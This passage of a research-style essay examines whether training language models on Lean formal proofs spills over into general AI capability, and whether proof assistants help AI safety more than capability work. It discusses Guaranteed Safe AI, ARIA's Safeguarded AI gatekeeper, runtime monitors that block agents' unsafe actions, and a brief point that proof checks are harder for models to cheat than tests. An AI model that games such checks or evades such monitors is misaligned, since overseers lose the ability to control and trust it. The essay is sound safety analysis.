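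| Google's olympiad model, 2025 | Advanced version of Gemini Deep Think | Not stated; theorem-proving data |
| Leanstral, 2026 | Specialist built on a general model family | Trained to work in Lean projects; amount not stated |
| Claude, for Fermat's Last Theorem | General-purpose internal research model | Not stated |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | Internal model still in training | Not stated |
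| Claude, for the Riemann hypothesis | Version not stated | Not stated |

The last row gives no model version because International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* doesn't name one. Without the version, nobody outside the company can compare that model's other abilities with those of its predecessors.

"General-purpose" describes a model's intended use, and a general-purpose model may still have been trained extensively in Lean. The zlib example is ambiguous in the same way, because even an AI with no special training for theorem proving has probably been trained on Mathlib.

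Mathlib alone would be a very small part of a general model's training data. De Moura put it at more than 2.2 million lines in March 2026. At a rough guess of 15 tokens a line, that is about 33 million tokens, or 0.0003 per cent of a ten-trillion-token pretraining run. If Lean has a large effect on a general model, it probably comes from machine-written proofs or from reinforcement learning that rewards proofs the kernel accepts. Companies can now produce machine-written proofs in bulk. The Fermat and Riemann proofs together contain about 30 million lines. Companies have published almost nothing about how much of this material they use.

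### Three explanations for the same progress

The first possible explanation is that formal training helped make the models general. AlphaProof reached silver a year before Google's general model reached gold, and Google trained the general model on theorem-proving data, which gives this explanation some support. But OpenAI reached the same score at the same time while deliberately avoiding Lean in the contest. The most heavily specialised provers also did badly on unfamiliar definitions and lost an important general skill, which suggests that a lot of Lean practice is not enough to produce a general reasoner.

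A second explanation is that general training made models good at Lean. This better explains the 2026 results, in which general models needed only tools and surrounding software to match or beat many specialists. The Fermat run also drew heavily on remembered literature and informal reasoning. However, the matched comparison at 8 billion and 32 billion parameters shows how much direct training on Lean can add. A company that wanted its general model to write good Lean would have good reason to include such training, and to outsiders the resulting skill would look like a product of general ability.

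The third explanation is that both abilities grew as companies used larger models, more computation and better training methods. Klingner and colleagues found that the cost of running a model explained about half the variation in miniF2F scores. On miniCTX, it explained only 11 to 23 per cent across all the models, but 55 to 60 per cent when they excluded specialist models. Cost is a crude proxy for size and computation, but the pattern suggests that skill at Lean comes largely with scale, except in specialist models.

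The research group Epoch AI reported in 2026 that models' benchmark scores correlate across domains, so a model that does well at mathematics tends to do well at other subjects. All three explanations predict this, so the correlation doesn't show which is correct. Suppose, for example, that scale accounts for three-quarters of the variation in models' Lean scores and three-quarters of the variation in their legal reasoning scores. If everything else that affects the two scores is unrelated, they will have a strong correlation of √0.75 × √0.75 = 0.75, even though training on Lean has no effect on legal reasoning in this example.

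A better test would be to compare models of similar overall ability and check whether those unusually good at Lean are also unusually good at subjects far from mathematics. Even then, a company that spends heavily on Lean may also spend heavily on programming, science or law, and outsiders couldn't tell which investment had improved its models in those subjects.

Abilities also vary more than a high correlation may suggest. In Klingner and colleagues' tests, Nemotron 3 Super and Qwen 3.5 came third and fourth on miniF2F but were about 20 points behind the best model on miniCTX. GPT-5.4 was average on miniF2F and near the top on miniCTX. If rankings change this much between two sets of Lean problems, success at mathematics is an uncertain guide to performance on work without formal answers. Understanding AI raises the possibility that a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle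 to plan a wedding. That would fit Hilton's forecast that superhuman mathematics will arrive well before general automation.

These systems are stronger evidence that general ability improves formal proof than that training on formal proof improves general ability. But they don't rule out that each improves the other, because a company could use a strong general model to write millions of Lean proofs and then train the next general model on them. Measuring the effect of those proofs on general ability would require a controlled comparison between the new model and a copy trained without them.

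## Why some researchers see a general-capability risk

No AI company has published the comparison that would settle whether formal training makes general models stronger, so researchers have judged the risk mostly by argument. The debate goes back at least to 2021, when language models could prove only fairly easy theorems. Much of it is about whether people who care about safety should help build such systems at all.

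### Weighing safety against capability

Almost any improvement in AI helps safety research a little, so a safety use alone doesn't make something a safety project. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika propose a stricter test, which is that the work should improve the ratio of safety to general capability. They ask researchers to report, alongside their safety results, any general gains the work causes as a side effect, which they call "capabilities externalities". They also suggest a more cautious option, in which safety research aims to avoid general gains altogether.

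Some researchers cite truthfulness as one example. A model can become more truthful by learning more facts, which also makes it more useful for other tasks. Honesty is a narrower goal, because a model can stop asserting things it has learned are false without learning anything new.

By 2024, safety researchers had a chatbot that looked up articles on AI safety and passed them to an existing language model. This made the literature easier to search without making the model more capable. A model trained to formalise any argument, by contrast, could apply that skill to a plan for training a stronger model as well as to a safety proposal.

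Suppose we had one score for safety and one for general capability, and a project raised them by fractions s and c. The ratio would change by a factor of (1 + s) / (1 + c). Here are some invented figures:

| Project | Safety score | Capability score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool for safety articles | +5% | 0 | +5% |
| Formalising model with some spillover | +20% | +10% | +9% |
| Formalising model with large spillover | +20% | +25% | −4% |

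With some spillover, the formalising model improves the ratio more than the search tool does, but it fails the cautious version of the test. With large spillover, it fails both versions. The result therefore depends on the size of the spillover, but most teams that train translators and provers have tested them only on formal tasks. There is also no single agreed score for safety or capability, and a different choice of benchmarks could reverse the result.

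*Safetywashing* (2024) compares dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability, and finds that scores on many of these benchmarks closely track both general capability and training compute. A developer could therefore present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety. The paper defines safety research as work towards goals that are empirically separable from general progress.

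Skill at faithful translation would probably fail that test. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues found that newer general-purpose models translate far more faithfully than older ones, so a safety group that reported a rise in this skill as its own achievement could be taking credit for general progress. But the correlation doesn't show that formalisation causes general progress. If general progress improves formalisation and not the reverse, work on formalisation may be unnecessary, but it isn't dangerous.

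### What Demski wrote about proof assistants

In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), Abram Demski argues that developers should make language models more useful for safety research than for capability research. In practice, Demski had found the opposite. Claude helped with programming but was useless for the mathematical and philosophical safety theory that Demski works on. Demski found this gap hard to explain, because both activities turn ordinary-language descriptions into formal specifications and differ mainly in the formal language they use. The essay reports a general impression, mostly of versions before Claude 3, rather than systematic experiments.

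The essay mentions proof assistants once, in a short list of obvious things to try. Demski suggests connecting language models to them and teaching the models to selectively formalise what a user is trying to reason about, and gives no warning about doing so. Elsewhere, Demski says some people respond to the idea of a model that is good at safety theory by saying that if AI could do that, we would all be dead. Demski thinks they would have said the same about programming a few years earlier, and suspects that models could become more helpful to safety research without advancing very much in other respects.

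In the comments under *LLMs for Alignment Research*, a reader described the strategy as "building very generally useful AI, but the good guys will be using it first". Demski's reply distinguished three proposals. The main one was to train models on detailed feedback from safety researchers, to make the models more helpful for safety research specifically, and to keep checking that this worked. The second was to build better tools for giving feedback, which could serve any field, but Demski expected them to make existing misuse problems only somewhat worse. The third was to train models to use proof assistants and to decide when to translate a user's argument into a formal language. Demski called this "a more concerning general-capability thing" and accepted that the reader's description applied to it.

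Demski did not explain the judgement, estimate the size of the effect or withdraw the suggestion. A likely reason for the distinction is that feedback from safety researchers is tied to their subject, whereas the ability to find hidden assumptions in an argument is not. The remark carries some weight because it is the considered opinion of someone who wanted the tool, but it is not evidence that the effect exists.

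Another reader worried that a helpful model would multiply everyone's efforts equally, when people already put more effort into capabilities than into safety. Demski shared this worry. Suppose capability research gets 90 units of effort and safety research gets 10, and a tool doubles the output of both. The ratio stays at nine to one, so the tool would be neutral by Hendrycks and Mazeika's test. But dangerous systems would arrive sooner, leaving less time for anything the tool can't speed up, such as legislation.

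In a February 2025 follow-up, *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Demski went further and suggested that safety researchers might work on certain capabilities themselves. Demski complained that models' proofs were becoming more convincing faster than they were becoming correct. As a fallback, a user could ask the model for a version that a proof assistant can check, and count the proof as a failure if the model couldn't supply one.

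One respondent pointed out that the proposal works only if the helpful capability and the dangerous one are different. If they are the same, research that brings one forward by a day does the same for the other, and safety researchers gain nothing they couldn't get by waiting for better tools. The respondent accepted that some aids, such as a bot that explains jargon on a discussion site, can be built without overcoming the main obstacles to dangerous AI.

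Training models to formalise arguments could advance general AI capability in four ways. The skill may transfer to other tasks, the methods and people may move to other projects, the proofs may become training data, and systems that are very good at mathematics may help design AI.

### Whether the skill transfers

*Is progress in ML-assisted theorem-proving beneficial?*, a 2021 forum question, was early in raising the possibility that theorem-proving ability could transfer to other tasks. The writer had hopes for the new Hoskinson Center for Formal Mathematics, led by Jeremy Avigad, because making mathematics clearer might also clarify problems about what motivates an AI. But the writer saw no way to limit which problems superhuman mathematical reasoning could solve, and so could not rule out that these would include how to pursue goals in the real world.

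The argument was mainly about memory. Neural networks at the time mostly reacted to their immediate input, and the prose they learned from was often imprecise and rambling. Formal mathematics records thoughts exactly, cites the earlier results each one needs and builds new results from old ones. The writer thought that a network that learned to predict what follows from a set of assumptions would have acquired the mind of a mathematician. The only reply about whether such progress was beneficial was "Unlikely", with a link to a discussion elsewhere.

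Part of this argument is out of date. Models now develop long chains of reasoning in ordinary language, and two of them reached olympiad gold that way, so sustained reasoning doesn't depend on formal proof. It is still hard to say where mathematical reasoning stops being useful, but the same is true of programming and physics. Controlled experiments are better evidence, and so far they have found small or ambiguous effects from formal training.

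In 2022 OpenAI's olympiad prover set off a sharper dispute online. One commenter called this kind of research "very harmful" and said it should stop. Another agreed about the danger but suggested saying that the research might have very harmful consequences in the long run, because people who didn't already agree would dismiss the blunter claim. The first commenter compared the work to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, and argued that it also did direct harm by breaking a norm that ought to exist.

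Another commenter found the criticism strange and thought the prover was some of the best capability work from an alignment perspective. They cited proposals for AI limited to science and engineering, and arguments against building AI that models people. On this view, a system with little knowledge of human psychology should be worse at manipulating us. This defends a prover that handles only formal statements better than it defends a translation model, which has to infer what a human writer meant. The defence is also weaker for most current provers because they start out as general language models, trained on a great deal of text about people.

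Some participants thought the result was too modest to cause much alarm. One noted that an existing Lean tactic for inequalities did most of the proving in OpenAI's displayed examples, while the model supplied the facts for the tactic to combine. A researcher who had built a different prover, Proverbot9001, said academics had worked on such systems for years, mostly in Coq and Isabelle. The researcher said Proverbot9001 could already prove nearly a quarter of the theorems in a verified compiler, and considered that a harder and more useful test.

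In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Hilton does not treat transfer from mathematics to other abilities as a dominant consideration. Hilton thought reasoning models might already show such transfer, but had not looked at experiments that remove mathematics from their training.

Past expectations about AI milestones give a reason for caution. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that could win olympiad gold would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson expected gold to become one more benchmark. In their 2026 conversation, *Grant Sanderson*, Patel conceded that Sanderson had been right. AI had improved in general by then, but general intelligence had not suddenly arrived with the medal.

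### How methods and people could carry over

Developers may learn things from building a prover that are useful outside mathematics, even if the prover itself does not. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, faced this objection in 2024 after DeepMind announced AlphaProof. Kosoy had written that AI proof assistants could greatly speed up agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goal-directed systems are and how they reason. The proposal was for a hypothetical project run by people who cared about safety. Kosoy explicitly did not endorse the same work at DeepMind and did not consider its parent company, Alphabet, a responsible actor.

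A reply argued that the main danger lay in the research behind the assistants, which could help companies build general models that reason better and so bring advanced AI closer. DeepMind's announcement seemed to support this, because it mentioned that the olympiad team had also tried a system built on the general model Gemini that reasoned in ordinary language.

Kosoy asked for a more specific mechanism, because developers outside mathematics have no easy way to generate large amounts of labelled data. The critic expected that general models would eventually become good enough to judge steps of reasoning themselves, though less exactly than a proof assistant. Someone who had built a groundbreaking prover would then be very valuable to any team trying to make such models reliable. At a company like Google, that person's ideas would probably spread even if the person didn't want to work on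 general models.

Kosoy answered that the project would rarely or never disclose its techniques, would keep its code private and maintain tight security, and might give access only to selected people. The critic agreed that this secrecy could work but doubted that such a group could afford the computation. If it couldn't, the research would have to happen inside a large company, where ideas spread.

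Later events fit parts of both positions. Google's general model, trained partly on theorem-proving data, won olympiad gold a year after the exchange. But Kripner and Straka's open copy of AlphaProof's search shows that a small group could at least build a competent system. Such a group would now have less reason to build a secret prover, because the prover would have to improve on general models that anyone can rent.

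Some methods have turned out to be far more general than the problems they were built for. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, points out that researchers developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and that these models are now useful across many subjects. Likewise, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, began as a way to improve machine translation. Neither of these advances depended on a proof assistant, however.

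Hilton considers the indirect benefits of work on superhuman mathematics more important than transfer of the skill itself. Such work would probably lead to general discoveries in machine learning and bring the company prestige and publicity. Hilton believes these benefits, along with the tractability of mathematics, are probably the main reason companies have prioritised it. But other capability research brings similar benefits, so this is mostly an objection to capability research as a whole.

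### Checked proofs as training data

Anyone can train a model on proofs that someone else's system has written. Most machine-written text contains errors that are hard to find, whereas Lean can filter out every invalid proof automatically. That could matter for pretraining. Patel describes a study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did, and that the main advances in data were improved filtering and synthetic text.

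The machine-written proofs published so far are small by the standards of pretraining. At 15 tokens a line, those of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis would together fill 0.0045 per cent of a ten-trillion-token training run. Filling one per cent would take more than 200 times as much. A company could produce that much, but a lot of it would be routine, and a proof that Lean accepts is valid but may not help a model learn anything.

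Kosoy's point about labelled data applies here too, because checked proofs are plentiful only where people can state problems exactly. Another participant in the 2024 discussion replied that skill in mathematics and code, where such data is easy to make, already seemed to carry over to AI agents' broader work. The controlled experiments with Lean and Rocq don't show that the formal part of the data matters.

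Proofs are harder to keep secret than methods. Mathematicians could check the Riemann proof quickly because it was public, and any company can now train on it. A cautious project could keep its proofs private, but then outsiders could not check them, and allowing such checks is much of the reason to use a proof assistant.

### Using mathematics to design AI

In the 2022 dispute, one participant argued from the Curry-Howard correspondence that there is no distance between solving mathematical problems and writing AI programs. The reply was that writing an AI is different from running it, and that nobody has to ask a mathematical system to design one. This is reassuring only if everyone with access shows the same restraint. The correspondence adds little to the worry, because nobody has a formal specification of an intelligent system.

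Some replies to Hilton were more concrete. One commenter noted that researchers still lack a complete mathematical theory of why deep learning works, and hoped that a superhuman mathematician could help them find one, so that they could design networks from theory instead of by expensive trial and error. The commenter suggested that such a mathematician might also help develop more efficient training algorithms and better theory for networks that carry information in the timing of signals, as brains do.

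Kosoy had already answered this type of argument in 2024, saying that progress in AI capabilities did not mainly come from theorems, so better theorem-proving would not speed it up much. If that ever changed, it would mean that people finally understood what they were building, which Kosoy thought would be great news in itself. That last point is less reassuring when a machine writes the theory, because a proof can be correct but too long or messy for anyone to learn from, as the Riemann proof has been so far.

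Another commenter on Hilton's post suggested that cheap proofs could change what people choose to formalise. Some industries might be able to describe their products exactly but still build and test prototypes because that costs less than waiting years for a mathematician. If solving a formal problem became almost free, a company could try dozens of designs a day for perhaps $1,000, where each prototype had once taken six months and $50,000. The figures were illustrative, and the commenter could not name an industry that fits. On this view, translating designs into formal language would be the main remaining cost, so a good translator would be a broadly useful technology even if learning to translate improved no other skills.

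### The Riemann proof as a warning sign

The concern became more urgent in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. In a response quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky said that the methods should generalise to making AI very good at anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. Weapons need about 90 per cent, so the stock is not immediately deadly, but the same production line might soon enrich uranium further.

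Part of the argument is that people had linked this result to dangerous AI in advance. Yudkowsky called it the obvious canary in the coal mine for dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI recalls that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* imagined an AI that converts the solar system into computing hardware to prove it. AI had earlier solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is also one of the Millennium problems. After that result, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved such problems. He objects to people who now say that everyone expected this and choose a new milestone to wait for.

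Mowshowitz notes that with earlier results, a sceptic could ask whether AI had solved whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it. Naming a test beforehand removes that explanation for the success. The timing also surprised most people. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof around 2035, and 35 days before it, Terence Tao had suggested perhaps 2050.

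These facts are good evidence that AI's mathematical ability grew faster than expected, but weaker evidence about its other abilities, because the people who chose the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign were guessing that a system able to prove it would be powerful in general. That guess could be wrong in the same way as Patel's guess about olympiad gold. Understanding AI also points out that nobody knows whether the breakthrough foreshadows faster progress in AI itself.

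Yudkowsky's argument concerns training against any reliable test, not just Lean. Anthropic has not disclosed how it trained the model involved. Formalisation adds to the concern by letting developers test more things. An argument in prose can't be checked automatically until someone translates it, so a faithful translator would make many more arguments usable for this kind of training.

### Patel's inference from mathematics to AI research

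A week before the Riemann announcement, Patel (2026) had argued at greater length, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that mathematics shows what will happen to AI research. Patel predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel grants that AI has advanced fastest on well-defined mathematical problems. The philosopher Toby Ord had argued that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding profound new fields of mathematics. This is a serious limitation in mathematics, because people value a solved conjecture mainly for the understanding it brings. Patel thinks it matters much less in machine learning, where companies want a recipe that trains a better model, even if nobody understands why it works.

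If AI progress often comes from combining existing ideas and trying many variations, it suits the same persistence and wide knowledge that have worked in mathematics. The transformer is an example of such progress. Before 2017, many researchers had already seen that attention, a way for a network to relate distant parts of a text, could speed up training and carry information over longer passages. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

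Patel also cites the evaluation group METR, which spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of Anthropic's own use of AI. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a survey of the debate by the economics writer Noah Smith, reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Smith cautions that the estimate depends on Anthropic's internal measure of capability and on data that outsiders can't see.

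Cindy Wu objected that someone has to define a metric before an AI can improve on it, and that "converting fuzzy concepts to formalized objects" that a model can't game is most of the work of building general AI. Patel replied that AI research already has good metrics, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

If Wu is right, turning loose ideas into exact ones is one of the central skills in AI development, and training models to do it is riskier than it looks. But writing a faithful Lean statement of a theorem is much easier than inventing a measure of intelligence, because the theorem already has a precise meaning. If Patel is right, AI research can speed up without proof assistants, because researchers can test a new training method by running it. Formalisation would then add little to a risk that exists without it.

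Other critics doubt that success on clearly scored tasks carries over to research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, Ramez Naam compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly than prominent forecasts implied. Naam attributes the gap partly to selection, because benchmarks are limited to tasks that a machine can mark, which leaves out messier work. Lean problems are an extreme case of such tasks, so the same caution should apply to them even more strongly.

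In an economic argument summarised in Smith's survey, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas say that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of it takes more research spending than the last. They infer from their model that new ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find. A large supply of machine researchers might therefore speed up progress by less than one would expect from their number.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to remain the bottleneck. AI can take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, but the work that connects those tasks is essential and hard to formalise. Narayanan observes that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship only moderately faster. A model that could formalise loose instructions as well as theorems might shrink the share of work left to people. Current translators are far from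 that, since they work on sentences whose meaning mathematicians already agree on.

### Whether one project makes a difference

Someone deciding whether to work on formalisation also has to consider what would happen without their work. Hilton notes that companies and individual researchers already have strong incentives to pursue superhuman mathematics, so one more person has a smaller effect, whether good or bad. If a safety group built a translator two years before it expected to need one, but a company would have released a similar one six months later, the group would have brought the technology forward by only six months.

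This consideration has become stronger since Hilton wrote in 2025. General models from the largest companies now formalise research mathematics, and the companies would keep improving them even if every safety researcher left the field. An open release of a new training method or a very large set of proofs could still matter, because other developers could use it immediately.

Hilton concludes that pursuing superhuman mathematics is "mildly preferable" to working on other capabilities, partly because Hilton expects mathematics to favour defence and alignment theory, but that the effects are not very different. Hilton would not choose it first for most people with the right skills, unless they were going to work on capabilities anyway.

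The commenter who condemned OpenAI's prover in 2022 wanted a norm against research that raises the risk of catastrophe. People who share that view are less persuaded by the argument that somebody else would do the work anyway, because such a norm can't take hold if each researcher uses that argument to justify an exception.

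## Whether safety research gains more than capability research

Some researchers accept that better formal reasoning would make AI more capable in general, but favour working on it anyway because they expect it to help safety research more than capability research. They hope to use it to prove theorems about AI systems, build software with guaranteed properties and check arguments too long for anyone to read.

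### Theorems about AI

Alignment theorists try to prove things about how AI systems, including ones not yet built, learn, reason and pursue goals. In September 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that a shortage of mathematical skill holds this work back far more than it holds back capability research. Companies mostly improve their models by adding computing power, finding better data and varying methods that already work, which often requires only basic university mathematics. A theory of why deep learning works would help them too, but they have managed without one. Millidge made this argument in a short, informal note, and thought that a shortage of programming skill holds back capability research more than alignment theory.

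The size of the advantage depends on how much of each field's time goes on proofs. If that share is m, and AI makes proofs ten times faster but nothing else, the whole field speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − m + m/10). Here are some invented shares:

| Field | Time spent on proofs | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 5% | 1.05 times |
| Alignment theory, if proofs are the main obstacle | 60% | 2.17 times |
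| Alignment theory, if finding definitions is the main obstacle | 10% | 1.10 times |

In the last row, even instant proofs would speed up the field by only 11 per cent. Millidge considered this possibility, noting that models had proved famous conjectures within well-developed fields but had not founded a new one. Millidge doubted that alignment needs a new field, because existing tools such as statistics, logic and Bayesian inference seem able to express its problems.

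Any benefit also requires people to use the mathematics for safety, and Yudhister Kumar argued in May 2026 that hardly anyone was preparing to do so. Kumar expected AI to solve well-specified mathematical problems more efficiently than almost any expert by early 2027. The forecasting group AI Futures gave median dates of June 2028 for an automated programmer and December 2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. If these forecasts are right, safety researchers will have more than a year when machines can prove almost anything but cannot yet take over AI research. Kumar cited a language model's estimate that organisations working on relevant tools had received $105 million to $145 million in total, at least half of it through one British programme.

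The Riemann proof makes the first part of Kumar's forecast look sound. The claim that safety research would gain more than capability research drew more doubt, and one reader asked which theory would help safety more. One defence was that theory has contributed little to deep learning in twenty years, with rare exceptions such as muP, a method for choosing training settings on a small model that still work on a large one. Capability researchers can try many things and keep whatever works, whereas a safety method may have to work every time. Another reader replied that some theory is just not useful for capabilities yet. For example, a full account of which solutions neural networks settle on might lead to better training algorithms.

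David Manheim, who considers mathematical safety research valuable, was more pessimistic in 2023. Manheim did not expect language models to help that research more than they helped capabilities, and so considered models that could do such work a net loss. Another participant in that discussion had kept several theoretical ideas private for over a year, because studying what planning methods can do may also show how to build a better planner.

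Other critics think that more proofs would do little for alignment theory. One of Kumar's readers knew of almost no well-defined mathematical problem whose solution would help much with advanced AI. Reducing a scientific or philosophical problem to mathematics is usually most of the work, and someone must do it before a prover can be used. A commenter in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), an online discussion, gave the example of reasoning about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Ordinary logic has no object that supports this kind of reasoning, so someone must first decide what properties such an object should have.

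Kumar replied that easily produced proofs can help people find definitions by letting them quickly test what a proposed definition implies. For example, a researcher who saw a proof that every rational number is even would immediately know that `Even` was the wrong definition for their purpose. Kumar thought this could help with problems that are nearly formal, such as breaking a neural network into understandable circuits. But Kumar agreed that some questions about values are still too far from mathematics, and that alignment needs conceptual insight more than guarantees.

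*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, written soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model, said alignment theorists had two or three months to prepare for strong provers, and suggested that each of them draw up 100 to 1,000 questions. The writer, an undergraduate, then spent a few weeks learning Lean and found that nobody had formalised most of the concepts the questions required, including computational complexity and Nash equilibria. The writer began to formalise them, but the project grew too large for one person. Textbooks define both concepts precisely, so formalising them requires translation rather than philosophical insight, and a good translation model could now do much of that work.

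Advocates can so far point to preparatory work, but not to a theorem from an AI prover that has made an AI system safer. In 2026 a mathematician started a public collection of problems in mathematics for AI safety, with more than 100 pages of open problems that Claude and GPT had generated. One commenter in the same discussion said that mathematics had so far mainly increased AI's capabilities, and that it would take a lot to persuade them this was about to change.

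### Guaranteed Safe AI

A more ambitious plan would use proofs to control AI systems themselves. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers combine three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

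Suppose an AI controls a pump that can raise the water in a tank by at most 2 centimetres a minute, and the water must never rise above 100 centimetres. A much simplified version in Lean would be:

```
theorem no_overflow (level rise : ℕ) (start : level ≤ 100)
    (pump : rise ≤ 2) (rule : level > 98 → rise = 0) :
    level + rise ≤ 100 := by omega
```

The world model consists of the assumption `pump` and the premise that the new level is `level + rise`. The assumption `rule` describes the controller, which must switch the pump off above 98 centimetres, and the conclusion is the safety specification. `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, finds the proof. Since the water ends each minute at or below 100 centimetres, the same argument applies to the next minute.

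The guarantee fails if rain falls into the tank, because the world model leaves rain out. The specification also has a gap, because a controller that never turns on the pump satisfies it even if the people who depend on the tank run out of water.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for doubt about the world model. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the tank, a one-in-10,000 chance of error each minute would reduce confidence in a proof of safety to about 87 per cent over a day. A one-in-a-million chance would keep confidence at 99.9 per cent.

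The paper, which Szegedy co-authored, suggests building the verifier with his loop between translation and proof. To limit the danger, it proposes a prover that would interact only with a proof assistant and train only on mathematics and computer science, so it would have little information about the outside world. The proposal is for a narrow safety tool, but its first step relies on a strong general language model to index and translate the literature.

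Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the plan still requires someone to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds also considers the parameters of even a small language model far beyond what verification tools can analyse. The proposal does not always require analysing the parameters, since a developer could verify each output or put a verified controller around the model.

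In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Andrew Dickson similarly argues that verifying a program can leave real-world risks unchecked. Engineers used a verification tool on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the tool checked the program's internal design, not the landing. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave most of that risk. Dickson also argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people could require simulating a human body. In 2022, simulating one very simple cell for 20 minutes was close to the limit of what was possible.

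A commenter accused Dickson of attacking a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues had made. Their examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Proving this does not require predicting the effects of every possible sequence. They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

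The specification is harder to defend, because nobody knows how to write one for a general-purpose AI. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the situation, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure may work until a capable system finds ways to satisfy it that people would reject. They suggest that AI could propose specifications, criticise them and produce cases where two proposed specifications give different results. This could expose the flaw in the tank specification, but people would still have to decide which outcomes they want.

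*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current methods could not give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that the only approach in real use is to monitor an agent's actions as it works and block those that break a rule. This gives guarantees only one or a few steps ahead. In one of the studies, blocking most of the unsafe actions did not reliably lead agents to complete their tasks safely.

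### What became of Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme, first led by David Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to show that a "gatekeeper" could let powerful AI act only when its actions came with a proof of safety. ARIA set aside £18 million for a non-profit body to develop the machine learning this required.

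It cancelled that part in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), that frontier models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain many of the necessary skills by default. It redirected the money to an open-source toolkit for writing and checking formal models. The decision supports the view that a safety group adds little by training its own formal reasoner when companies are about to build better ones.

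The toolkit may also help those companies. Dalrymple said the companies were eager for difficult new training tasks, and that ARIA would release the toolkit openly so they could use it to advance formal reasoning. A kernel's check is a better training signal than a set of software tests because it is harder to cheat. Dalrymple thought both sides would benefit, since better models would make the tools more useful. Someone worried about capability spillover could describe the same arrangement as a safety programme supplying training material to frontier companies.

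Nora Ammann took over the programme in 2026 (ARIA, 2026). Ammann writes in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Extending proofs to systems such as power grids remains a hope, but verified software is the nearer goal.

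### Verified software

Long before the current models, Alex Ray suggested in an online exchange that better provers could lead to a world where "defense wins" and strong information security is normal. Ray thought a purely mathematical prover was less likely to be catastrophic than an AI for science and engineering in general, though also less useful. Someone replied that people would still have to work out what the specifications should say, and that better provers would not help much with the hard parts of that. Ray agreed, and had assumed the point was obvious.

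Ray's optimism also depended on provers remaining closer to very powerful game-playing programs, as they were at the time, than to systems that could read and understand every mathematics paper. If research moved towards such systems, Ray expected it to have no special advantage over other AI research. This condition matters more now because training models to formalise informal arguments is a move in that direction.

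Verified software can improve security. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme that tested formally verified components on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The components held up under sustained attack by specialists. But people wrote the proofs at great expense, and the effort grew quickly with the size of the system.

AI has begun to reduce that cost. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Code could write complete Rocq proofs about software, and did so better than systems built around a specialised search procedure. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote a collection of security software, and a verification tool proved all 49,280 of the conditions it generated. Whole projects are harder. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of Lean software projects, found that on difficult tasks agents often failed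 to keep code and proofs consistent, so a change in one place broke proofs or caused errors elsewhere.

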